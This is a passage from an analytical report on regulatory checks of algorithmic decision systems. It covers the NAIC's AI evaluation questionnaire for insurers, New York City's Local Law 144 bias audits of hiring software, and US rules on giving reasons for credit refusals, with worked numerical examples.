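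Exhibit B covers the governance programme, and the examiner can use a narrative or a checklist version. The narrative version has questions on board reporting, vendor oversight, and whether the people who test a system are independent of those who built it. For systems that affect consumers, the insurer should also explain how it finds errors and whether it cut staff when it introduced them. The checklist has 16 topics, such as staff training and complaint handling, and the insurer cites the document and page where its programme deals with each.

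Exhibit C has 15 fields for each high-risk model, including its version, purpose, limitations, testing and any action that authorities have taken over it. The insurer decides which models are high-risk. Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, including weather, criminal convictions, voice analysis and race. For each type that a model uses, the insurer explains the use and states whether the data came from its own records or from a vendor, which it must name.

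The narrative version of Exhibit B has 23 items, and all but two are requests for the insurer to "discuss" or "provide" something. An examiner who only confirms that the insurer replied has done a presence check, and an insurer with a bad model but well-written answers will pass. The answers are more useful as a starting point for stronger checks.

| Exhibit | Consistency check | Possible re-performance |
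| --- | --- | --- |
| A: counts and inventory | Compare the inventory with software contracts and payments to vendors | Rate several models independently, using the insurer's own risk method |
| B: governance programme | Open the cited pages, then look for records that staff followed them | Repeat one validation from the insurer's files |
| C: high-risk models | Compare the last test date with the date of the current version | Recompute a reported test result from the original data |
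| D: data | Compare the listed data with the model's actual inputs | Re-run past decisions without one type of data |

Exhibit C has fields for a discussion of testing and the date of the last test, but none for the results. Suppose an insurer completes the form and reports that it last tested its fraud model in March 2025, but it installed the current version in January 2026. The two dates show that nobody tested the version in use. Suppose the insurer also writes that the model classified 92% of 1,000 past claims correctly. An examiner could check this by running the current version on those claims, but would have to ask for them separately. If the model got only 870 right, that would justify a much closer look.

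The exhibits also contain no pass criteria. New York's department lists metrics for measuring gaps between groups, and Colorado's draft sets thresholds, but NAIC's supplement has neither. NAIC states that the questions create no new requirements for a governance programme. An insurer therefore doesn't break a rule by answering "no" to a question, and an examiner who wants to penalise it must find a violation of existing insurance law.

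NAIC's definition of an "adverse consumer outcome" has the same effect. It covers only decisions that harm a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards, so an insurer that explains how it evaluates the risk of such outcomes is explaining how it evaluates the risk of breaking the law. A lawful decision that leaves many customers worse off doesn't count, and the form doesn't help an insurer that is unsure what the law prohibits.

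### What changed during the pilot

Version 4.0, which the states used in the pilot, only implied several of its requests, and insurers and examiners had trouble with its terms. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes in version 5.0, explains how the drafters responded.

The most useful change is probably the explicit request for a model inventory. An examiner can check a list of model names for omissions, which is hard to do when an insurer only reports "14 models" in a grid. Bank examiners have long been able to make findings from such lists. The checklist's request for document names and page numbers also helps, because an examiner can use them to check in five minutes whether the policy exists and covers the topic. Finding out whether anybody follows the policy still requires a sample of actual decisions.

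In the narrative version, the drafters added a question about how the insurer "ensures explainability and transparency" in models that make or recommend decisions. The question repeats the principle's vague wording almost unchanged. An insurer could answer by describing a software package that ranks a model's inputs by importance, and the examiner would have no standard for judging whether that is enough. A better test would be to choose 20 refused applicants and have the insurer explain each refusal from its records.

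Version 5.0 also separates generalized linear models (GLMs), which insurers have used for decades to set prices, from other models. A common form of GLM multiplies a base price by a factor for each characteristic. For example, a driver with a base price of $500, a factor of 1.4 for age and a factor of 1.1 for location would pay $770. Anyone with the table of factors can see how the insurer got the price.

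In November 2025 the drafters deleted the definition of a GLM because they wanted the tool to cover all AI and machine-learning models, according to NAIC's *AI System Evaluation Tools* (2025), which collects objections to the draft and the regulators' replies. In July 2026 the American Council of Life Insurers, the life insurers' trade association, asked them to exclude GLMs and a related type of model in which the effect of a characteristic can follow a curve. It argued that supervisors already understand these models and that reporting them would add work for little benefit. The drafters restored the definition but kept GLMs in scope. They also gave GLMs their own columns in Exhibit A, which lets an examiner see when an insurer uses only GLMs and decide to stop there.

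That seems a reasonable compromise. A visible factor of 1.1 for location can still be a proxy for race, so seeing the factor isn't enough to tell whether a price is fair. The trade association also cited the European insurance authority's view that the risks of GLMs arise mainly from governance and business practices rather than the models' structure. But most of the supplement's questions are about governance, so this is a better argument for asking about GLMs than for leaving them out.

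### A threshold that the insurer may set

Insurers in the pilot were confused about what counted as a material financial impact. Version 5.0 uses a definition from NAIC's handbook for financial examiners, which defines materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner would see the insurer's financial position differently. The examiner can set the amount or let the insurer use its own, which the insurer must then disclose and justify.

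The choice can change the answers considerably. This invented insurer has six models, and the second column gives the loss each could cause in a year before any controls.

| Model | Possible loss | Direct consumer impact | Material at $2 million | Material at $20 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car insurance pricing | $30 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reserve forecasting | $15 million | No | Yes | No |
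| Claims settlement | $12 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Investment allocation | $8 million | No | Yes | No |
| Reinsurance purchasing | $3 million | No | Yes | No |
| Fraud detection | $1 million | Yes | No | No |

Raising the threshold from $2 million to $20 million cuts the number of models the insurer reports as having a material financial impact from five to one. The claims and fraud models still appear in the columns for consumer impact, which have no dollar threshold, but the models for reserves, investments and reinsurance no longer appear under either financial or consumer impact. Together these models could cause $26 million in losses, more than the threshold that excluded each of them. The insurer would still count the systems that contain them in the column for systems in use, but an examiner couldn't tell from that number which models had been left out. The examiner could find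 them in the inventory, but only after asking for it to cover those areas of business.

Materiality can also keep a consumer model out of the later exhibits. Suppose the fraud model wrongly blocks 5,000 claims of $200 each. Customers lose $1 million, which hardly affects the finances of a large insurer. The insurer sets its own criteria for high risk, and the instructions for Exhibit C tell it to take materiality into account. The insurer could therefore rate the model "moderate" and never fill in the 15 fields for it.

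Disclosing the threshold reduces this problem but does not remove it. An examiner who knows the threshold can compare it with the one the insurer gives its financial auditor, or with those of insurers of a similar size, and can ask the insurer to complete the form again using a lower one. If the insurer had not disclosed its threshold, the examiner would have seen one material model and had no reason to ask about the others.

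### What would count as evidence

On August 13, 2026, about two weeks before version 5.0 came out, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, gave a presentation to the working group. Imsirovic said the presentation didn't change how AM Best rates companies, but much of it covered what an insurer should be able to show besides a policy.

For predictive models, Imsirovic would look for monitoring that led to action. If a model drifts, meaning its performance declines as conditions change, the insurer should be able to show that it adjusted a threshold, restricted the model's use or added human review. A dashboard that has never led to a change is weak evidence. To show human oversight, an insurer should be able to give an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. For agentic AI, Imsirovic wanted tested permissions, logs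 detailed enough to reconstruct what happened, and a way to stop the system and return it to a safe state.

This resembles the old US bank guidance, which suggested treating a pattern of model changes after validation as evidence that reviewers had influence. Such records are harder to fake than a policy because they refer to particular dates, people and decisions that an examiner can trace. A single example proves much less, since a claims department that accepts 50,000 recommendations a year can surely also find one that somebody overturned. An examiner would learn more from the share of recommendations that staff overturn, and from planting several obviously wrong recommendations among the real ones to see how staff respond. A low overturn rate is ambiguous by itself, because staff may agree with the model because it is good or because they have only 30 seconds to review each claim.

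Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, asked whether insurers were starting to put their procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that most of what AM Best heard came through conversation, that insurers' most consistent answer about governance was that a human is in the loop, and that there hadn't been much documentation to see. This is one analyst's impression, and AM Best has no formal process for collecting such information. Insurers may also have files that they would show an examiner but not a rating agency. Still, the reply gives some reason to expect that examiners who request documents will find insurers that can only describe their controls verbally.

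Version 5.0 includes questions about human involvement and monitoring, but none that asks for an example of either changing a decision. States can modify the form, so an examiner could add that question.

Imsirovic also warned that approving a model isn't the same as approving its use. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that giving the same AI models ten times the computing budget in simulated cyberattacks improved their performance by 59%. An insurer could likewise give an AI agent more attempts, better tools or wider permissions without changing the model's name or version, so those two fields in Exhibit C would stay the same. The insurer could record such permissions in the exhibit's field for limitations and guardrails, but the exhibit doesn't specifically ask for them.

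### Objections from insurers and consumer advocates

Insurers' trade groups objected to the project from the start. In a December 2025 letter included in NAIC's *Combined Comments*, the American Council of Life Insurers urged regulators to develop the tool more thoroughly before piloting it. According to Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, several groups wrote jointly that the pilot was one-sided, had no set duration and could expose participants to penalties.

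Other complaints were that the form would burden insurers and that regulators seemed to be using it to create requirements. The regulators replied that a shared form would stop states from asking about the same thing in very different ways. They said that nothing in it was required practice and that they would use it only in examinations they had already planned. Some states did this in the pilot, but others sent the questions as an ad hoc questionnaire. *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advised insurers to treat a pilot request as, in practice, an early examination, since their answers could influence what examiners look at later.

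The trade groups won several changes. By version 5.0 the drafters had dropped the rows for legal work and for services to insurance agents, as the life insurers had asked in July. An insurer can also refer the examiner to answers it has already given another state, which the examiner may accept. The drafters didn't adopt the life insurers' proposal to list the laws that count as "insurance regulatory standards", although a list would have made the definition of an adverse outcome easier to apply. They also kept Exhibit D, which the life insurers' association had wanted to delete as burdensome and of little value.

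An earlier concession may have been a bigger loss. In November 2025, after health insurers and consumer representatives commented on the burden or clarity of the questions about consumer complaints, regulators agreed to remove them and look for another way to gather the information. Complaint counts are a crude measure of outcomes, because many people who receive a wrong decision never complain, but a sudden rise after an insurer installs a claims model would be a good reason to inspect the model. The version 5.0 checklist covers only whether the insurer has a process for tracking complaints about AI.

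The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which represents a group of health insurers, wanted naming vendors to be optional because it might breach confidentiality agreements, according to Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States*. The NAIC answered such concerns by saying that responses have the same confidentiality as other examination material. Vendor names are among the few answers that supervisors can check across companies. If a vendor has 40 insurers as customers in a state and only 31 of them list it, the other nine need to explain the omission. Names would also reveal when many insurers depend on the same product, a risk that an insurer can't see from its own records.

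Consumer advocates had nearly the opposite complaint, calling NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance" (Hilton 2025, *Switching Sides*). The questionnaire's lack of pass criteria supports them. Regulators could answer that they don't yet know enough about insurers' systems to set sensible criteria, and that a questionnaire is how they would find out. That answer is persuasive only if they publish what they learn and then set criteria.

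### The vote and the pilot's results

NAIC planned two more drafts after version 5.0. Survey responses from states and insurers would inform version 6.0, which would be open for public comment for 14 days. Version 7.0 would go to a vote at the Fall National Meeting. NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) lists public discussions of the supplement on October 8 and November 2 and a working group session at the national meeting on November 16. Adoption by NAIC would not by itself require states to use the form, because the exhibits are optional.

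The results that NAIC published over the summer are about the questionnaire itself. By June 1, all 12 states had sent inquiries or were preparing to, and at least one had reached Exhibit C, according to the minutes in NAIC (2026). The regulators had found they needed clearer definitions and tighter language on materiality. In August, Florida's representative called the pilot effective because of the states' continued engagement and collaboration.

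Neither the June nor the August minutes include the number of insurers that had an incomplete inventory, had never tested a high-risk model or had to change one because of the pilot. Individual answers are confidential, but totals for the 12 states could be published without identifying any insurer. Those totals would still leave out models that insurers failed to mention. A state could estimate how many were left out by choosing several insurers that had completed Exhibit A and searching their contracts, payments and software for unlisted models.

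States can also still ask their own questions. NAIC (2026) told them in February that the pilot didn't rule out other action on AI. In November, California, one of the 12 pilot states, was asking insurers about their use of AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

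## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City prescribes a calculation for hiring software, whereas the state insurance commissioners ask insurers dozens of questions but prescribe no calculation. Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, requires employers that use certain tools to hire or promote people to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year, and to publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

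New York City employers have to post their test results on a website, so researchers have been able to collect them and look for faults. Banks' and insurers' results mostly stay in confidential examination files.

### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, if that output substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

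Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software and judge every applicant on the software's score, an interview and a work sample. The first gives the score a weight of 40% and the interview and work sample 30% each. The second weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the software scores applicants identically at both. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging their decision.

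Other tools are exempt because of how they were built or when employers use them. The law covers a tool only if a computer helped choose its inputs and their weights, so a points formula that the personnel department wrote by hand doesn't count. The law also leaves out software that employers use before anyone has applied for a specific job, such as to search a résumé bank or invite applications, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*. A tool that invites few women to apply therefore needs no audit, and if a second tool treats the women who did apply the same as the men, its audit will show a perfect ratio.

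### How the auditor calculates the ratio

The auditor can't have helped build, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates 23 impact ratios from the groups' selection rates: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations of sex and race.

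In the city agency's own example of a résumé screen, 215 of 412 white men advance, or 52.2%, the highest rate among the 14 groups that combine sex with race or ethnicity. Of 164 Black women, 75 advance, or 45.7%, so their impact ratio is 45.7 / 52.2 = 0.88. Native American women have the lowest ratio, 0.79, but the example includes only 17 of them, of whom seven advance. If one more had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do here, but must justify the exclusion and report the group's size and selection rate.

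Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide whom to interview. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for everyone assessed. In the agency's second example, software scores applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men score above the median, but only three of 12 Asian women do, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33.

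The median is a convenient threshold, but employers set their own in practice, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women take a test, and the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers.

| Threshold | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above the median (published) | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
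| Top 20 (who gets an interview) | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.25 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 1.00 while interviewing four times as many men as women. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps across the whole range of scores, which would reveal this disparity.

Auditors normally use records of the tool's real assessments, which can come from several employers. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' records, while one that has used it must contribute its own. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which means any data other than those records. The agency has set no specific requirement for statistical significance and few for test data, according to an article on JD Supra. The summary only has to explain where the test data came from and why the auditor didn't use real records.

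### Publication without a pass mark

Employers must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of people, the rate and the ratio for each group. They must also publish the number of people whose race or sex is unknown and the date the employer began using the tool. Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, and can do so on their website, in the job posting, or by post or email. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

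The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer whose "culture fit" software gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33 could publish that figure and keep using the software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* confirms that the law doesn't require any specific action based on an audit's results. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law. The consumer agency's web page about the audit law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites the public to report a missing audit, summary or notice but doesn't mention bad results.

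New York therefore requires employers to test outcomes but checks only whether they publish the results. Employers comply if they publish their ratios and break the law if they don't, regardless of how good or bad the ratios are.

The fines give the second employer little reason to publish. According to the text of the law in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Local Law 144*, the penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. The published ratio could help someone bring such a case. For an employer with bad results, paying the fine or hoping to avoid it may be cheaper.

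### Employers with nothing on their websites

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The study can't show how many of the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, or its software may play too small a part in its decisions to be covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have posted its audit on a page that the students didn't find. It may also have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it because it disliked the results. Some of these employers are complying with the law and others are violating it, but a job seeker who finds no audit can't tell which.

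Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The term describes what the public can know about an employer, not a legal status between compliance and violation. Researchers can count employers that acknowledged the duty and met it, but they can't count violations because they don't know which employers have the duty. The city agency doesn't know either unless it investigates.

Colorado's insurance rule offers a partial remedy by requiring insurers that use no external data to file a signed statement saying so. New York could require a similar statement from every large employer, listing its hiring software and explaining why each tool falls outside the law. An official could then check the statement against the employer's software contracts, and the employer would find a false statement much harder to excuse than an empty web page.

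Employers' freedom to decide also affects what we can conclude from the published audits. Wright and colleagues gathered 386 impact ratios from 13 audit reports, and 96% were above 0.8. Most hiring software may treat groups fairly equally, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Suppose 60 of 100 covered employers have good ratios and 40 have bad ones. If half of the first group publish but only a tenth of the second, the public sees 30 good audits and four bad ones. Good audits would then make up 88% of those published, compared with 60% if every employer had published as required.

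### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit that employers, vendors or auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, and the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. Gerchick works at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has argued for stronger audits, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

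Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. This can be true even though 96% of individual ratios were found to be above the threshold, because an audit can contain 23 ratios or more. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio among 20 would be 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%. This comparison is rough because the samples differ and the ratios in an audit aren't independent, but it shows why one low ratio is weak evidence against a tool. The agency's résumé example would count among the 53% because of its ratio for 17 Native American women.

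All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. In the other 59%, the disadvantaged group varied.

A bigger problem is that some ratios had little or nothing to do with how the tool treats applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, and 9% didn't make clear what kind of data they used. In at least one case, the auditor had generated fake applicants' scores with a standard random-number function. Random scores assigned without regard to race or sex put about the same share of each group above the median, so the ratios will be close to 1 for any tool, including one that rejects every woman. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection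 rate.

Real records can mislead too if the auditor pools them. Suppose two employers use the same software but set different thresholds for advancing.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer A | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

Employer B can comply with the law by contributing its records and publishing the pooled ratio of 0.94. Readers of the real audits often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published them. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, and thought it likely that audits of HireVue's hiring tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington shared some underlying analyses. All of the duplicates they identified were in audits by one firm, DCI Consulting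 Group. Lawful pooling may explain the duplicates, but a shared figure doesn't show applicants how a particular employer treats them.

Simple checks, which an official could have done with a checklist and a calculator, turned up more faults. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 under the city's formula, because the denominator is the highest group's rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these were audits of HireVue tools by DCI, which described an aggregation method that sometimes led to a different comparison group. In some tables, a group's selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, though rounding may explain part of this. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but it was missing for 86% of the audits. Employers that still use a tool also need a new audit every year, but the team found 2024 successors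 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants usually don't have to state their race or sex, and many don't. Some of this data was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Auditors report the number of applicants with missing data but leave them out of the ratios. New York employers may not impute or infer the data, according to Workforce Bulletin's *New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Publishes FAQs*, whereas Colorado's draft test for life insurers would infer missing race data from names and addresses.

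Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. Suppose that n people in a group applied and s of them were selected, and that the race of x other applicants is unknown. If all x belong to the group, its true selection rate must satisfy

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool selected none of the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

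In a hypothetical audit, 45 of a group's 100 known applicants advanced, and another 50 applicants are of unknown race. The most selected group has a selection rate of 0.5, so the employer reports an impact ratio of 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. If all 50 unknown applicants belong to the group and none advanced, its selection rate is 45 / 150 = 0.30 and its ratio is 0.60. If all 50 belong to the group and all advanced, its rate is 95 / 150 = 0.633 and its ratio is 1.27, which means this group would have been the most selected. The published 0.90 is therefore consistent with either a serious disadvantage or a clear advantage for the group.

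Among the real ratios for which the calculation was possible, 70% could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because people who don't state their race are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, if the group makes up a fifth of known applicants, ten of the 50 unknown applicants would belong to it. The range narrows to between 45 / 110 and 55 / 110, or ratios of 0.82 to 1.00, so the group passes in every case.

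The 28% depends on an assumption that may also be wrong, for example if applicants who expect discrimination are less willing to state their race. Both figures show how many of the published ratios are compatible with a low true ratio, not how many tools have one.

Auditors could narrow the range without knowing anyone's race, because the tool's records show which of the unknown applicants it selected. Suppose it selected 20 of the 50. In the worst case for the group, all 30 rejected applicants belong to it and none of the 20 selected do, so its selection rate is 45 / 130 and its ratio is 0.69. In the best case, the rate is 65 / 120 and the ratio is 1.08. That range is still wide, but it's much narrower than 0.60 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for unknown applicants and uncertainty ranges for every ratio, but the city doesn't require either.

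### The Comptroller checks the agency

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

The city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. If all 17 were real violations and included the one the agency found, the agency detected about 6% of them.

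That figure is rough because the 17 potential violations are unconfirmed and one company could account for several. The comparison is still useful because few supervisors' checks have been repeated by a stricter reviewer using the same files, and a difference this large is hard to explain by a few borderline cases. The Comptroller's auditors attributed the weak reviews to a failure to follow procedure. The agency had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to it.

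The number of violations among all employers is probably much larger. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, so all had at least tried to comply. Neither review could find employers that used a covered tool but published no audit.

The agency relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring software. Staff misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached the agency. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer. Most of the test calls didn't appear in the system as complaints about hiring software.

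This makes the small number of complaints almost worthless as evidence of compliance. In September 2024, an agency spokesperson said it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Even a working telephone line might not have brought in many complaints. Hilke Schellmann, who wrote a book about hiring algorithms, told the news service that applicants usually receive a rejection or hear nothing, and don't know why. Applicants who don't know that software was involved have no reason to look for an audit.

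The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources.

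The second reason is more convincing than the first. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head at the time told the City Council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed. Sources also disagree about whether the agency may investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to do so, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

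Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting, which performs bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DCI would gain customers if the city fined employers without audits, though closer scrutiny of published audits could also expose faults in its own work.

Conditions for enforcement have improved since the Comptroller's report. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of 2026, and the mayor has given the agency more money and staff. It also has a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But an August overview by the Washington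 Legal Foundation (2026) described "enforcement gaps" under Local Law 144, and the agency does not appear to have announced a major case under the law by early December.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The city's rules bar auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but one of them still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports poor results may not get next year's contract. Gerchick and colleagues found that one firm, BABL AI, judged whether tools had "passed" various standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool. This doesn't prove that the firm was lenient, because clients whose tools failed may have fixed them before publishing an audit or chosen not to publish.

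Pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India, provide good evidence on whether payment affects audits, though no experiment appears to have tested this for bias audits. Certain factories in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, as employers or vendors do in New York.

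Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned these factories an auditor instead of letting them pick one, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their figures matched the technicians'.

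Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When technicians repeated the measurements, 59% exceeded it, so the auditors had detected at most about 12% of the violators. Many of their false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so lack of skill can't explain the false readings. The factories with the new audits also reduced their pollution.

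The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. It also took place where auditors had more reason to lie than they do in New York. Gujarat could shut down a factory that exceeded a legal limit, so the factory's owner benefited from a false reading. A New York employer can legally publish any ratio, though one below 0.8 is still embarrassing and may attract a lawsuit.

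A more important difference is that the Gujarat auditors often reported false numbers, whereas many of the problems in New York come from numbers that are correct under the rules. Honest auditors with no financial ties to the vendor would still use the median, pool the data and leave out applicants of unknown race. Independent payment would help most where the auditor has a choice, such as between real records and test data. New York could also copy the repeated measurements fairly cheaply by having a second auditor recompute the ratios from the raw records for one audit in ten. This would expose arithmetical errors and selective use of data.

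### Which employers to inspect

Better audits still wouldn't reach employers that never commission one, so the city would have to inspect those employers. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, which tested how a regulator should choose which factories to inspect. The regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections for half of the 960 factories in the study, and the researchers required it to assign the extra visits at random.

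The factories that received extra inspections complied only slightly more often. The regulator's ordinary inspections concentrated on factories it already suspected, and found more extreme violators than the random inspections did. The researchers used a statistical model of the regulator's choices to estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. Half of the factories could expect less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might get ten.

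The threefold difference comes from the model, not from a direct comparison in the experiment, and it depends on what the regulator knew. Gujarat's inspectors had some idea which factories polluted most because they had visited many of them before. New York's agency began with almost no such knowledge, and its review of 32 companies concentrated on employers that had already published an audit.

The Comptroller's auditors suggested that the city look for leads in federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. Vendors' customer lists would probably be more useful, because the city could use them to find employers that have bought a scoring tool but published no audit. The agency would still need to ask each employer how much weight it gives the score.

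Random inspections would let the agency test its own statement that non-compliance isn't widespread. If it examined 200 randomly chosen employers and found that 60 used a covered tool, 45 of them without an audit, it could estimate that about three-quarters of covered employers were breaking the law. Leads and complaints can't produce that estimate because they don't come from a representative group.

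## Reasons for refusing credit

People rejected by hiring software usually never learn why, but US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. Congress added this requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. New York later asked its insurers for something similar. The required document is a letter to the person affected, who can read it without waiting for an examiner.

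Congress wanted the letters to serve two purposes. A lender that has to explain a refusal should be less willing to discriminate, and an applicant who knows the reason can improve their credit or correct a mistake in their file. Both purposes depend on the lender giving its real reason.

### The rule and its checklist

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, is responsible for Regulation B, which turns the Act into detailed rules. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must come with reasons, or with notice that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". Statements that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the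 qualifying score are insufficient, so an examiner can fail some notices just by reading them.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it looks odd. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, though the commentary says more than four are unlikely to help.

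A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the main factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score, which may be only one part of the lender's decision, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy ECOA.

Lenders can write their own notices or use the sample forms in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The first form has a checklist of 23 reasons, including bankruptcy, length of employment and excessive obligations, with a space for "Other". Using the form properly satisfies the duty to state reasons, but ticking the nearest available reason isn't proper use. For example, a lender that counts only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", because the printed "credit references" would be wrong.

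### What the two circulars added

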